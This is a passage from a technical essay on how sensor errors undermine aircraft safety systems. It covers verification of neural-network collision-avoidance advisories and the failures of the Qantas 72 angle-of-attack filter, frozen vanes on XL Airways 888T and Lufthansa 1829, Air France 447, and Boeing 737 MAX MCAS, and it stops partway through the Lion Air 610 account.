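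The theorem applies to each collision state separately, so 0.63% is a proven minimum only for the state where it occurred. For the networks, it is only the lowest value found by sampling, and a state between the samples might need less. The designers also tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next state to test. It got close to the minimum in about 110 searches, compared with more than 200 for random sampling, but it usually settled on a state that needed 0.65%. The 0.63% state lay in a region where the results change abruptly from one state to the next. An engineer therefore cannot treat 0.63% as a safe limit. Bak and Tran, who let the speeds vary, had already found collisions in the early prototype networks with no sensor error.

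Bearing was the most sensitive input. When the search allowed errors only in bearing, an error of 4.96 degrees was enough to cause a collision. This weakness is unfortunate because bearing is difficult to measure with a transponder.

Most of the collision paths needed false readings on more than 75% of their steps, and none needed only one false reading. The largest errors tended to come near the end of the path. A brief disturbance is therefore less of a concern at these noise levels than a lasting error, which again fits badly with how bearing errors behave. However, the search looks only for the paths with the smallest errors, so a larger error might cause a collision with fewer false readings.

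### Probabilities and stored corrections

A fixed error bound describes some sensors poorly. Engineers often model sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution, in which large errors are rare but an error of any size is possible. A proof that covers every possible error would then have to cover every possible reading. The alternative is to calculate how likely the network is to break a rule.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that a network's output is correct. Their method divides the inputs into boxes and uses a verifier to find those where the network always satisfies the rule and those where it always violates it. The total probability of the first group is the lower limit, and one minus the total probability of the second is the upper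 limit. The undecided boxes account for the gap between the limits, so the method keeps splitting the most probable of them.

In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) bounded the probability of each of the five ACAS Xu advisories when distance and bearing contain errors. They took 25 random encounters and let both inputs vary by up to 5% of their full range. Each calculation took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. They also tested nine ACAS Xu networks on the rule that clear of conflict must not have the lowest score. (They call this property 2, but it differs from the property 2 that Reluplex checked.) One network obeyed the rule with a probability between 98.5% and 100%. For another, the bounds were 92.3% and 97.2%, so it breaks the rule at least 2.8% of the time under the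 assumed noise.

These figures describe a single run of a network, and it is hard to estimate the risk of a collision from them. Suppose a network gives the wrong advisory 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong advisory in a minute is about 70%, but one wrong advisory may do no harm, and none of the smallest-error paths to a collision depended on a single false reading. If the errors persist, fewer minutes contain a wrong advisory, but wrong advisories come many in a row, which is more dangerous. The probability for a single run is 2% in both cases.

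*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability of a collision over a complete encounter for networks that advise climbs and descents. The paper models uncertainty in how the aircraft move, but assumes that the networks receive the exact state. The intruder accelerates at random, and the pilot responds a second late and accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

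In another approach, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the networks' mistakes altogether. For *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, they ran networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS on every entry of the original tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system first checks these stored corrections, called the safety net, and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The horizontal networks were right for 99.65% of the entries, and together with the corrections they take up less than 5 MiB.

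The combined system matches the table exactly, but only at the table's grid points. It rounds any state in between to the nearest grid point. The horizontal table has 41 bearings for the full circle, which puts them 9 degrees apart if the spacing is even. Near the middle of such an interval, a small bearing error can make the system round to the wrong grid point. The safety net then guarantees that the system gives the table's advice for the wrong position. In the four-variable model, the safety net improves SOF, the software, but does not change IN, the sensors.

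The table is not necessarily safer than the network. Irfan and colleagues analysed the ACAS sXu table in the same way as their networks and could prove a separation of only 781 ft for the table, compared with 1,000 ft for the networks.

### Missing and false aircraft

All these methods treat sensor error as a difference between the true state and the state that the network receives. If the sensors miss an intruder, the network receives no state for it, so a bound on the difference does not cover this case. This can happen with gliders and ultralights, which may not carry transponders. ACAS X can also use radar and cameras to find them, but Katz, Moss and colleagues note that the performance of these sensors is difficult to model. Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every possible intruder has ADS-B.

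Proofs can account for an aircraft that the sensors detect late. Julian and Kochenderfer calculated how long HorizontalCAS could ignore an intruder and still avoid it. According to their formula, the proof succeeds if the system starts to respond when an intruder straight ahead is 11,600 ft away, but fails at 10,000 ft. This gives engineers a detection range that the sensors must achieve, but someone still has to show that they achieve it for every aircraft the system might encounter.

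The opposite problem is a false track, where the tracker reports an aircraft that does not exist. The system may then turn the aircraft away from the false track and towards real traffic. An attacker can produce false tracks. TCAS gives no avoidance instruction when it is very uncertain about a track, which prevents some unnecessary manoeuvres but could leave the pilot without a warning about a real aircraft.

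The tracker can also make mistakes when its sensors work properly. ACAS X uses identification codes to decide which tracks belong to the same aircraft. If there are no codes, it goes by how close the tracks are, so it could merge two aircraft flying near each other into one. The advisory logic would then receive a plausible set of weighted states for one intruder and nothing for the other. Averaging over those states would not reveal the mistake, because none of them includes the second aircraft.

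## Qantas Flight 72: false angle-of-attack data that passed the filter

Like the tracker in ACAS X, the flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 check and combine sensor readings before acting on them. On 7 October 2008, false readings got through these checks on Qantas Flight 72 from Singapore to Perth. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 ft in clear weather when it suddenly pitched nose down, throwing people without seat belts against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, it pitched down again, less sharply. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

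The false data came from an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU). The air data part of an ADIRU uses readings from probes on the fuselage to calculate the airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The inertial part uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate the aircraft's position, orientation and ground speed. An A330 has three identical ADIRUs so that the failure of one doesn't endanger the flight. Each has its own AOA vane and sends its data to all three primary flight-control computers.

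In cruise, the angle of attack is usually 2 to 3 degrees. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down when they calculate a high value. The pilots cannot override this command while it lasts. At cruising speed, two protections can act together, one moving the elevators by up to 4 degrees and the other by up to 6.

### How the filter worked

For most quantities, the computers used the median, or middle value, of the three ADIRUs' readings. They treated the AOA differently because of where the vanes were. Vane 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, vanes 2 and 3 could both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote vane 1. Airbus therefore used the average of AOA 1 and AOA 2, with these rules to keep out bad values:

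1. Every 40 milliseconds, compare all three values with their median. If one differs by more than a set threshold for over a second, ignore that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As long as AOA 1 and AOA 2 are both close to the median, use their average, and limit how fast the result can change.
3. If either of them differs from the median by more than the threshold, use the last good result for the next 1.2 seconds.
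4. After 1.2 seconds, accept the average of the current AOA 1 and AOA 2 without comparing them with the median or limiting the change. Then return to normal operation.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so the computers had to accept a new one at that point. This was safe in the ordinary cases. If AOA 1 jumped to a false value and stayed there, the computers rejected ADIRU 1 after one second and used AOA 3 in place of AOA 1. If the false value lasted less than a second, it was gone before the computers had to accept a new value.

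The gap was a second spike that was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. If both spikes were shorter than a second, the computers did not reject the ADIRU, and they accepted the second spike as a good value. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with this sequence:

| Time since the start of the first spike | AOA 1 | AOA 2 | AOA used by the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
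| Within 1 s | back to normal | 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° (average) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | back to normal | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

ADIRU 3 was working normally, so the median would have stayed near 2.3 degrees throughout.

The computers responded to the 26-degree AOA value by moving the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, the most that the two protections could command together. The limit on how fast the AOA value could change made things worse by delaying the return to the correct value. The command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 ft before it climbed back. A larger spike, with AOA 1 above about 58 degrees, would have done less harm, because the average would have exceeded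 30 degrees and the system would have switched to a mode without one of the two protections.

The second pitch-down happened even though the aircraft had three computers. Each computer has two channels that calculate commands separately and check each other. The channels read the AOA at slightly different moments, so their commands differed during the first pitch-down, and the first computer handed over control. But the other computers ran the same algorithm on the same data, and the second computer was in control when the nose dropped again. To reproduce the second pitch-down, Airbus had to simulate at least four spikes and two periods of remembered values.

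### Where the spikes came from

An ADIRU sends each value as a 32-bit word containing a label, such as "angle of attack", a number, and a status field that marks the number as valid or invalid. The investigators concluded that ADIRU 1 had sometimes combined the number for one quantity with the label for another. For example, the AOA spikes of 50.625 degrees fit altitude data labelled as AOA. In binary, the aircraft's altitude of 37,000 ft is 32,768 plus 4,096 plus some smaller terms. In an AOA word, the bits for the two large terms stand for 45 and 5.625 degrees, which add up to 50.625. The evidence was strongest for Mach number, where 88% of the spikes exactly matched the altitude at the time. Some of the later AOA spikes did not match the altitude.

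The ADIRU's own checks missed the problem. Its range check ran before the mix-up occurred, and it accepted any AOA from −40 to 90 degrees, so it would have passed these spikes even if it had run later. The unit added a parity bit, which lets a receiver detect a corrupted word, after the mix-up, so the bit was correct for the wrong word. The unit marked almost all its inertial data as invalid but sent the air data spikes as valid, which meant only that its tests had found no fault in the air data.

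The ATSB could not establish what started the mix-up. It found that a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near Learmonth, were all unlikely causes. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck one of the chips, but there was too little evidence to decide. The same ADIRU had failed in the same way in September 2006, which suggested a slight weakness in its hardware, yet it passed extensive tests. A similar unit on another Qantas A330 failed this way in December 2008. Those two failures and the one on Flight 72 were the only known cases in over 128 million hours of operation.

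### The errors the designers expected

Airbus had considered that a false AOA might cause a nose-down command that the pilots could not counteract. In its safety assessment, it classified this failure condition as hazardous, one level below catastrophic. It identified only one cause, two ADIRUs sending false values at the same time, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had also considered errors from a single ADIRU, including spikes, and concluded that the filter could handle all of them. It knew that AOA spikes occurred on many flights, but it had never seen more than a few on any one flight.

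The ADIRU's manufacturer had analysed ten kinds of faulty output, such as frozen, drifting and oscillating values. One of these, "indeterminate output", was broad enough to include repeated spikes, but the manufacturer did not discuss them in the analysis.

Any filter depends on a fault model, a description of the errors that can occur. This filter worked if the false values from an ADIRU came in one unbroken stretch. A stretch longer than a second led to rejection, and a shorter one ended before the computers needed a new value. This argument is valid for step changes, runaway values and single spikes, which the filter handled as intended. The filter failed on Flight 72 because ADIRU 1 produced a pattern outside the fault model.

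An earlier fix created the gap. Airbus had first used the A320's algorithm, which had no remembered value. During a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected vane 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to handle two vanes failing in the same way, but the new design was vulnerable to repeated spikes from one ADIRU.

Even with a faulty ADIRU, the spikes rarely had the timing needed to pass the filter. In the 2006 incident, they caused false stall warnings for half an hour but no reported change in the flight path. Flight 72's recorder captured more than 40 AOA spikes, although it stored only one value a second, and the filter stopped almost all of them. No other A330 or A340 had pitched down for this reason in over 28 million flight hours.

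From these figures, the ATSB calculated a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure condition. But because this estimate rests on a single event, a standard 95% confidence interval extends to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the true rate could have exceeded the limit. Airbus had a stricter target of 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the chance of even one such event in 28 million hours would have been under 3%.

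### What a proof would have needed

Airbus wrote the requirements for the flight-control system in a formal graphical language and generated much of the code from them automatically. This reduces errors in turning requirements into code, but the gap was in the requirements. The ATSB describes reviews, simulations and tests of the design, but no proof that a single faulty ADIRU could not cause a pitch-down.

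The investigators thought automated safety analysis would probably not have found false inputs a specific time apart, because such methods had mostly dealt with simple, permanent faults. This is a fair judgement of how engineers used the methods at the time, but the filter's timing is simple enough for a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. At one sample every 40 milliseconds, one second is 25 samples and 1.2 seconds is 30. Two counters can track both periods, and they have only about 800 combinations.

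Suppose the model checker had to show that, in steady flight with ADIRUs 2 and 3 working correctly, the AOA used by the computers never differs from the true value by more than a small margin. From the filter's rules, we can work out the result for different fault models:

| What ADIRU 1 can do in the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Jump to a false value and stay there | Proof succeeds |
| Drift steadily away from the true value | Proof succeeds |
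| Produce one spike of any length | Proof succeeds |
| Send any value at any time, marked as valid | Proof fails, for example with spikes at 0 and 1.2 s |

So formal methods could have found the gap, but only with a fault model that allowed repeated spikes. The last model in the table is the easiest to write down because it requires no knowledge of how ADIRUs fail, but it requires the filter to withstand patterns that may never occur. The median would meet this requirement, but it would bring back the problem of sideways flight. A proof of the complete design would therefore also need to state how far healthy vanes can disagree.

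The ATSB points out that a requirement to withstand every failure of a single ADIRU might not have led to further analysis, because Airbus already believed that the filter met it. That is plausible if engineers check the requirement by thinking of possible failures. A model checker would also try sequences that nobody had thought of, but someone would first have to decide that this small software change was worth modelling. The investigators believed that systematically examining all types of input, especially at the transitions between the filter's modes, would probably have revealed the problem.

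### The redesign

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off the air data part of an ADIRU if its inertial part reported a fault. When the second unit failed that December, the crew did this within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

Airbus then removed the 1.2-second remembered value from the algorithm. The new version still averages AOA 1 and AOA 2, but it adds consistency checks and permanently rejects an ADIRU whose AOA keeps oscillating. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, incorrect data from any one ADIRU does not affect the redesigned algorithm, though Airbus had believed the same about the old one. Airbus also reviewed how the computers processed other ADIRU data and found further weaknesses, but these mattered only if one of the three units was already unavailable.

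The ADIRU was harder to fix because nobody knew what had caused the mix-up. Its manufacturer tried comparing the unit's outgoing labels and numbers with the expected ones, but this interfered with the unit's faster tasks. The manufacturer instead tightened an existing test in which the unit sends a dummy value and reads it back. If the test now fails on two output lines from either part of the unit, that part stops transmitting.

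## Redundant sensors that failed together: XL Airways 888T, Lufthansa 1829 and Air France 447

On Qantas Flight 72, only one of the three air data units was faulty. On three other Airbus flights, ice disabled several sensors at about the same time, and only one of those aircraft, Lufthansa 1829, landed safely. On Lufthansa 1829 and XL Airways 888T, the false readings agreed with each other and the computers relied on them. On Air France 447, the readings disagreed and the computers handed control to the pilots.

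### XL Airways 888T

In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased Airbus A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand. A workshop in Perpignan, France, had repainted it, and on 24 November workers rinsed dust off the fuselage. The maintenance manual required them to tape over the gaps around the AOA sensors first. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that they had left the sensors unprotected, according to extracts from its report in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016). Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and stayed there for three days. The sensors' vanes are heated in flight, but the Flight Safety Foundation notes that the insides of the sensor bodies are not.

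On 27 November, two XL Airways pilots and an Air New Zealand pilot flew the aircraft to check its systems. In level flight at 32,000 ft, between 15:04 and 15:06 UTC, the water froze and the two vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both readings were normal for cruise and close to each other, so the computers gave no warning.

One of the checks was to slow down until the stall protection activated. Airbus's manual for such flights specifies 14,000 ft for this check, and the crew should work out beforehand the speeds at which the protection should activate and when to abandon the check. But the pilots had no training for check flights, and air traffic control had already refused some of their manoeuvres, so they improvised. They began the check at about 4,000 ft on the approach to Perpignan and levelled off at 3,000 ft.

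The protection could not act because the two stuck vanes still showed a cruise angle. The speed display was also misleading. It marks the speeds at which the protections should begin, but the BEA found that these marks were too low and fell in proportion to the aircraft's speed. The proportionality follows from a simple model of level flight, in which lift equals weight and depends on the angle of attack and the square of the speed. Software can therefore use the current speed and angle to calculate the speed at which the aircraft would reach a given larger angle. If the measured angle never changes, the result is always the same fraction of the current speed, so the aircraft can never slow down to the mark. With a fraction of 80%, for example, the mark would be at 120 knots when the aircraft flies at 150, and at 96 knots when it has slowed to 120.

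The crew waited for the protection to activate while the speed fell through 107 knots, the lowest it should have allowed. At 99 knots the third vane, which still worked, triggered the stall warning. The nose was then 18.6 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft was sinking slightly, which implies an angle of attack of about 20 degrees in still air. Using the median of the three vane readings would not have helped, because it was 4.2 degrees.

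The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, which was the standard response. But in the previous 35 seconds the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, all the way to its nose-up limit. A working protection would have stopped the trim earlier. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged. The computers treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to direct law, a mode without protections or automatic trim, which left the stabiliser at its limit. A message to trim by hand appeared, but none of the pilots did so. The nose rose to 57 degrees, the speed dropped below 40 knots, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first stall warning. All seven people on board died.

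The BEA attributed the accident to the crew losing control after an improvised demonstration in which the blocked sensors kept the protections from working. The aircraft's computers estimated its weight both from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight and fuel burned. With the vanes stuck, the two estimates diverged and the computers displayed "CHECK GW" (gross weight), but the pilots did not notice the message. Comparing the estimates revealed a problem that comparing the vanes with each other had missed, because the fuel calculation did not depend on the vanes.

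### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao for Munich in rain with 109 people on board. Eight minutes later, at about 19,500 ft and −35 °C, vane 1 froze at 4.2 degrees, and a minute after that vane 2 froze at 4.6 degrees, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. The third vane kept working, but the computers that control the elevators used only vanes 1 and 2 as long as both passed their checks.

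On the A321, the stall protection acts when the angle of attack reaches a threshold called AlphaProt, which falls as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) increases. Near the top of the climb, the aircraft accelerated to Mach 0.675 and the threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, below the 4.5 degrees at which the computers' value for the angle of attack was stuck.

With the autopilot on, the protection would not have activated until the measured angle was one degree above the threshold. But the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disengaged the autopilot at 08:03:52, so the protection activated at once. It lowered the nose to bring the measured angle down to the threshold, but the measured angle could not change, so it kept commanding nose-down. The descent also increased the Mach number, which lowered the threshold further below the measured angle.

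Pulling the sidestick back commands a larger angle of attack, up to a limit called AlphaMax. AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees when the descent began, but it too falls as the Mach number rises. Once it drops below the frozen sensor reading, even a full pull commands a smaller angle than the computers register, and the nose continues down. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's directive *AD 2015-0087* (2015) warns that in the worst case full backward stick cannot stop the descent.

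Lufthansa 1829 did not quite reach that point. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the nose still sank to 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft descended at 4,000 ft a minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. By 08:05:20 the aircraft was level at about 27,000 ft, having lost some 4,000 ft, but the captain had to keep the stick two thirds of the way back to hold it there.

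During the descent, the computers rejected the third air data unit, the only one with a correct angle of attack. They compared each of the three values with the average of all three. Judging from the aircraft's pitch and rate of descent, the true angle was probably about 2 degrees. The other two values were both 4.5 degrees, so the average was about 3.7. The correct value was therefore 1.7 degrees from the average, and the false ones only 0.8. Whenever two of the three sensors give the same false value, the correct one is twice as far from the average as they are, so it exceeds the rejection threshold first.

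The computers were already ignoring vane 3 when they calculated the angle, so this rejection did not cause the descent, but it made the fault harder to find. A maintenance display listed sensor 3, and Lufthansa's technicians suggested by text message that the crew switch off the third unit if necessary. The crew did so at 08:36, but nothing changed, and they switched it on again. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off unit 2 at 08:59. With unit 3 already rejected, the elevator computers had only one unit left and changed to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections. The stall protection switched off, and the captain could let go of the stick after holding it back for almost an hour. The aircraft landed in Munich at 09:49. The manufacturer later examined all three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that could explain the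 blockage.

Airbus had known about this danger for two years. In 2012, all the AOA sensors on another of its aircraft had stuck during a climb. An Airbus bulletin, copied in the pilots' forum thread *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, warned that the protection could then force the nose down as the Mach number rose, and instructed crews to leave only one air data unit on. EASA issued an emergency directive that December, *AD 2012-0264-E* (2012). In 2013, a US directive required airlines to replace the conical plates on the A320 family's sensors with flat ones. But the Lufthansa pilots searched their handbook and found no procedure that fitted their situation. Airbus and EASA issued one a month after the incident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later replaced its earlier directives with one that required airlines to replace certain sensors and test the heating of others.

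### Air France 447

Air France 447, an A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. It had three sets of airspeed measurements, each using a pitot tube, a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. At 35,000 ft, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes. The speeds disagreed and, as the Flight Safety Foundation puts it, the flight-control system was "reacting as designed" when it rejected the data. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the controls changed to alternate law. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The final report of the BEA gives this sequence:

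| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What the recorders show |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The speed on the left display falls from about 275 to 60 knots, and the standby display soon follows |
| 31 s | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots, after 29 seconds of false readings |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees |
| About 1 min | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
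| About 1 min 40 s | The stall warning stops, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees and the aircraft falling at about 10,000 ft a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

The pilot flying, not an automatic response to the false speeds, pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 ft and lost speed. The other co-pilot noticed that the speeds had been lost and that the flight controls had changed to alternate law, and he repeatedly asked the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose for a while, but pulled up again when the stall warning sounded, even after the speeds were correct. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

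The stall warning depended on plausible air data. When the aircraft was deep in the stall, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. A check that discards extreme readings as faults can therefore silence a warning when the aircraft really is in an extreme state.

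The BEA's list of causes, quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), includes the inconsistent airspeeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but they lacked training in doing so by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Airbus and Air France knew that the tubes were prone to icing and had begun to modify them, but had not reached this aircraft. EASA had recognised how serious the problem was but decided not to make the change mandatory.

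### Keeping control or handing it over

The change to alternate law helped the Lufthansa crew because it switched off a protection that was acting on false data. On Air France 447, the same kind of change removed stall protection when the pilots needed it. The A330's angle-of-attack data showed the stall developing, but the computers had disabled the protection because the airspeed readings disagreed.

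When sensors disagree, handing control to the pilots works only if they can establish what is wrong before the aircraft gets into danger. The Lufthansa crew had plenty of height, and after the first minute they had time to consult technicians. The Air France crew had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning began. On XL Airways 888T, the handover came when the aircraft was already close to stalling and trimmed fully nose-up at less than 3,000 ft.

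In a more recent incident, on 28 May 2023, an Air France A350 with 323 people on board was returning to Osaka because of a weather-radar fault when its radome, the nose cone that covers the radar, collapsed at 30,000 ft. The disturbed air affected several probes at the front of the aircraft, according to the BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025). The computers rejected several sources of air data and switched between normal and alternate law. The aircraft remained under control for almost two hours, mostly on autopilot. When the displayed speeds began to jump on the approach, the crew disconnected the autopilot, switched one side to a backup speed and flew by hand. One co-pilot checked the displays against a table of pitch and thrust settings. The table stopped at 210 tonnes and the aircraft would weigh about 248 at landing, so the crew had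 to extrapolate. They landed without injuries.

These pilots had some advantages over those of Air France 447. There were four of them, they had heard the damage happen, and they had a backup speed that was reliable as long as the engines ran fast enough. Alerts can also lead crews to suspect the wrong instrument. The ATSB found that one A320 alert for disagreeing air data could lead crews to suspect the angle of attack when the cause was a brief difference in airspeeds.

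### When agreement is misleading

Majority voting relies on sensors failing independently, partly because unrelated faults would rarely produce the same false value. Its guarantees therefore hold only up to a set number of simultaneous sensor faults.

This assumption failed on both flights with frozen vanes. On each flight, two vanes measured the same airflow correctly until they froze within minutes of each other, so they stuck at similar angles and gave false readings only 0.4 degrees apart.

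The pitot tubes on Air France 447 failed less uniformly. The standby speed stayed wrong for about half a minute longer than the speed on the left display, so the computers could detect that the speeds disagreed. If ice had affected all the tubes equally, the speeds could have been wrong and still matched. Whether the automation acted on bad data or handed control to the pilots therefore depended partly on how evenly the ice formed, which designers cannot control.

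Some causes of common failure are easy to miss because they lie outside the aircraft's wiring and software. Sensors 1 and 2 on the XL Airways aircraft were on opposite sides of the fuselage, which protects against damage to one side, but the workers rinsed both sides. All three sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft had the same part number, so they would have shared any design weakness, and all three flew through the same rain and cold air. Sensors can also share a weakness in how they are tested. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), an account by two BEA investigators, notes that watertightness tests for AOA sensors could use a different installation from the one on the aircraft. The investigators did not consider this a cause of the XL Airways accident, but called it "a safety loophole".

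More identical vanes would help against independent failures. With five, for example, three good vanes could outvote two frozen ones. But the 2012 incident shows that ice can block every vane on an aircraft, and then no vote can give the right answer.

A different kind of measurement offers better protection. In still air, the angle of attack of an aircraft with its wings level is roughly its pitch minus the angle of its flight path. Gyroscopes and accelerometers can supply both without a vane. Shortly before the XL Airways aircraft stalled, this calculation would have given about 20 degrees, while the frozen vanes gave about 4. Vertical gusts make the calculation less accurate, so software would have to allow for them before rejecting a vane. The calculation also needs to be independent in practice, because a single faulty unit can supply both the air data and the inertial data, as happened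 on Flight 72.

### The proposed heaters for older Boeing 737s

Frozen vanes are still a problem. On 18 August 2026, the FAA proposed a directive for the Boeing 737-300, -400 and -500, which are older than the 737 MAX. It followed false stall warnings on MD-90 airliners. Their control columns shook as the aircraft accelerated to cruise speed at the top of the climb, the same phase of flight in which Lufthansa 1829 had problems. Some of the MD-90's AOA sensors did not produce enough heat to keep ice from forming around the vane's pivot, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*. Water can enter the pivot on the ground in wet conditions and freeze before or after take-off. Boeing found that some of these 737s use sensors with the same weakness. An earlier FAA rule required airlines to inspect the sensors on the still older 737-200 and replace the affected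 ones.

The new proposal covers 133 aircraft registered in the United States. Airlines would have to fit external heaters to the cases of the left and right sensors, at an estimated $2,125 per aircraft. Some aircraft would also need new wiring, circuit-breaker panels or other changes costing up to $109,883. The FAA accepted comments until 2 October.

The heaters address the shared cause, whereas a third sensor of the same type could freeze along with the other two. But they add the assumption that both heaters work. A heater that fails on a warm day has no visible effect on the vane, so the proposal also requires airlines to test the system repeatedly.

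## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation driven by one angle-of-attack vane

The Airbus computers accepted false readings even though they compared several sensors. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes on any flight, and it could repeatedly command the nose down based on that vane's reading. Lion Air 610 crashed after such commands on 29 October 2018, as did Ethiopian Airlines 302 on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

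### What MCAS was for

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and mounted them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, as in a tight turn or close to a stall, these engines make the control column lighter to pull than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to hold it up. The FAA (2020) notes in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that the aircraft does not normally fly in these conditions, so MCAS was not needed on most flights.

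The original logic worked like this:

1. MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the Mach number, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second.
3. The movement was smaller at high speed, where the stabiliser has more effect. At low speed it could reach 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
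4. Once the measured angle had fallen well below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back and was ready to act again.
5. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after the pilot released them, it could give a new command if the measured angle was still too high.

With a vane stuck at a high value, the fifth rule produced an endless cycle. Each command moved the stabiliser a further amount from its current position, and the software set no limit on the total. Pulling back on the column normally activates a switch that stops the automatic trim from moving the stabiliser nose-down, but MCAS bypassed that switch because it had to work while the pilot was pulling. The pilots could still reverse each movement with the trim switches. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and move the stabiliser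 with a hand wheel.

### A larger movement and one trigger fewer

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. That version activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high. The load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. Accelerometers measure the load factor, so a faulty vane alone could not have activated MCAS in ordinary flight.

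Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where an aircraft can approach a stall in nearly level flight. The load factor is then close to 1, too low to meet MCAS's second trigger condition, so Boeing removed that condition. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which was much more than the original safety assessment had specified, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Both changes made sense for handling the aircraft near a stall, but they also allowed a single vane to cause a stabiliser movement about four times as large, in any phase of manual flight with the flaps up.

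Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic. Because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement or repeated false activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing also followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. In that time, MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.8 degrees, which a pilot can easily reverse with the trim switches. Boeing therefore relied on the pilots' reaction, rather than a second sensor, to protect against a faulty vane.

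### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft was less than two months old when its left AOA sensor began to fail intermittently on 9 October 2018. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced it with a sensor that a repair shop in Florida had refurbished. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high.

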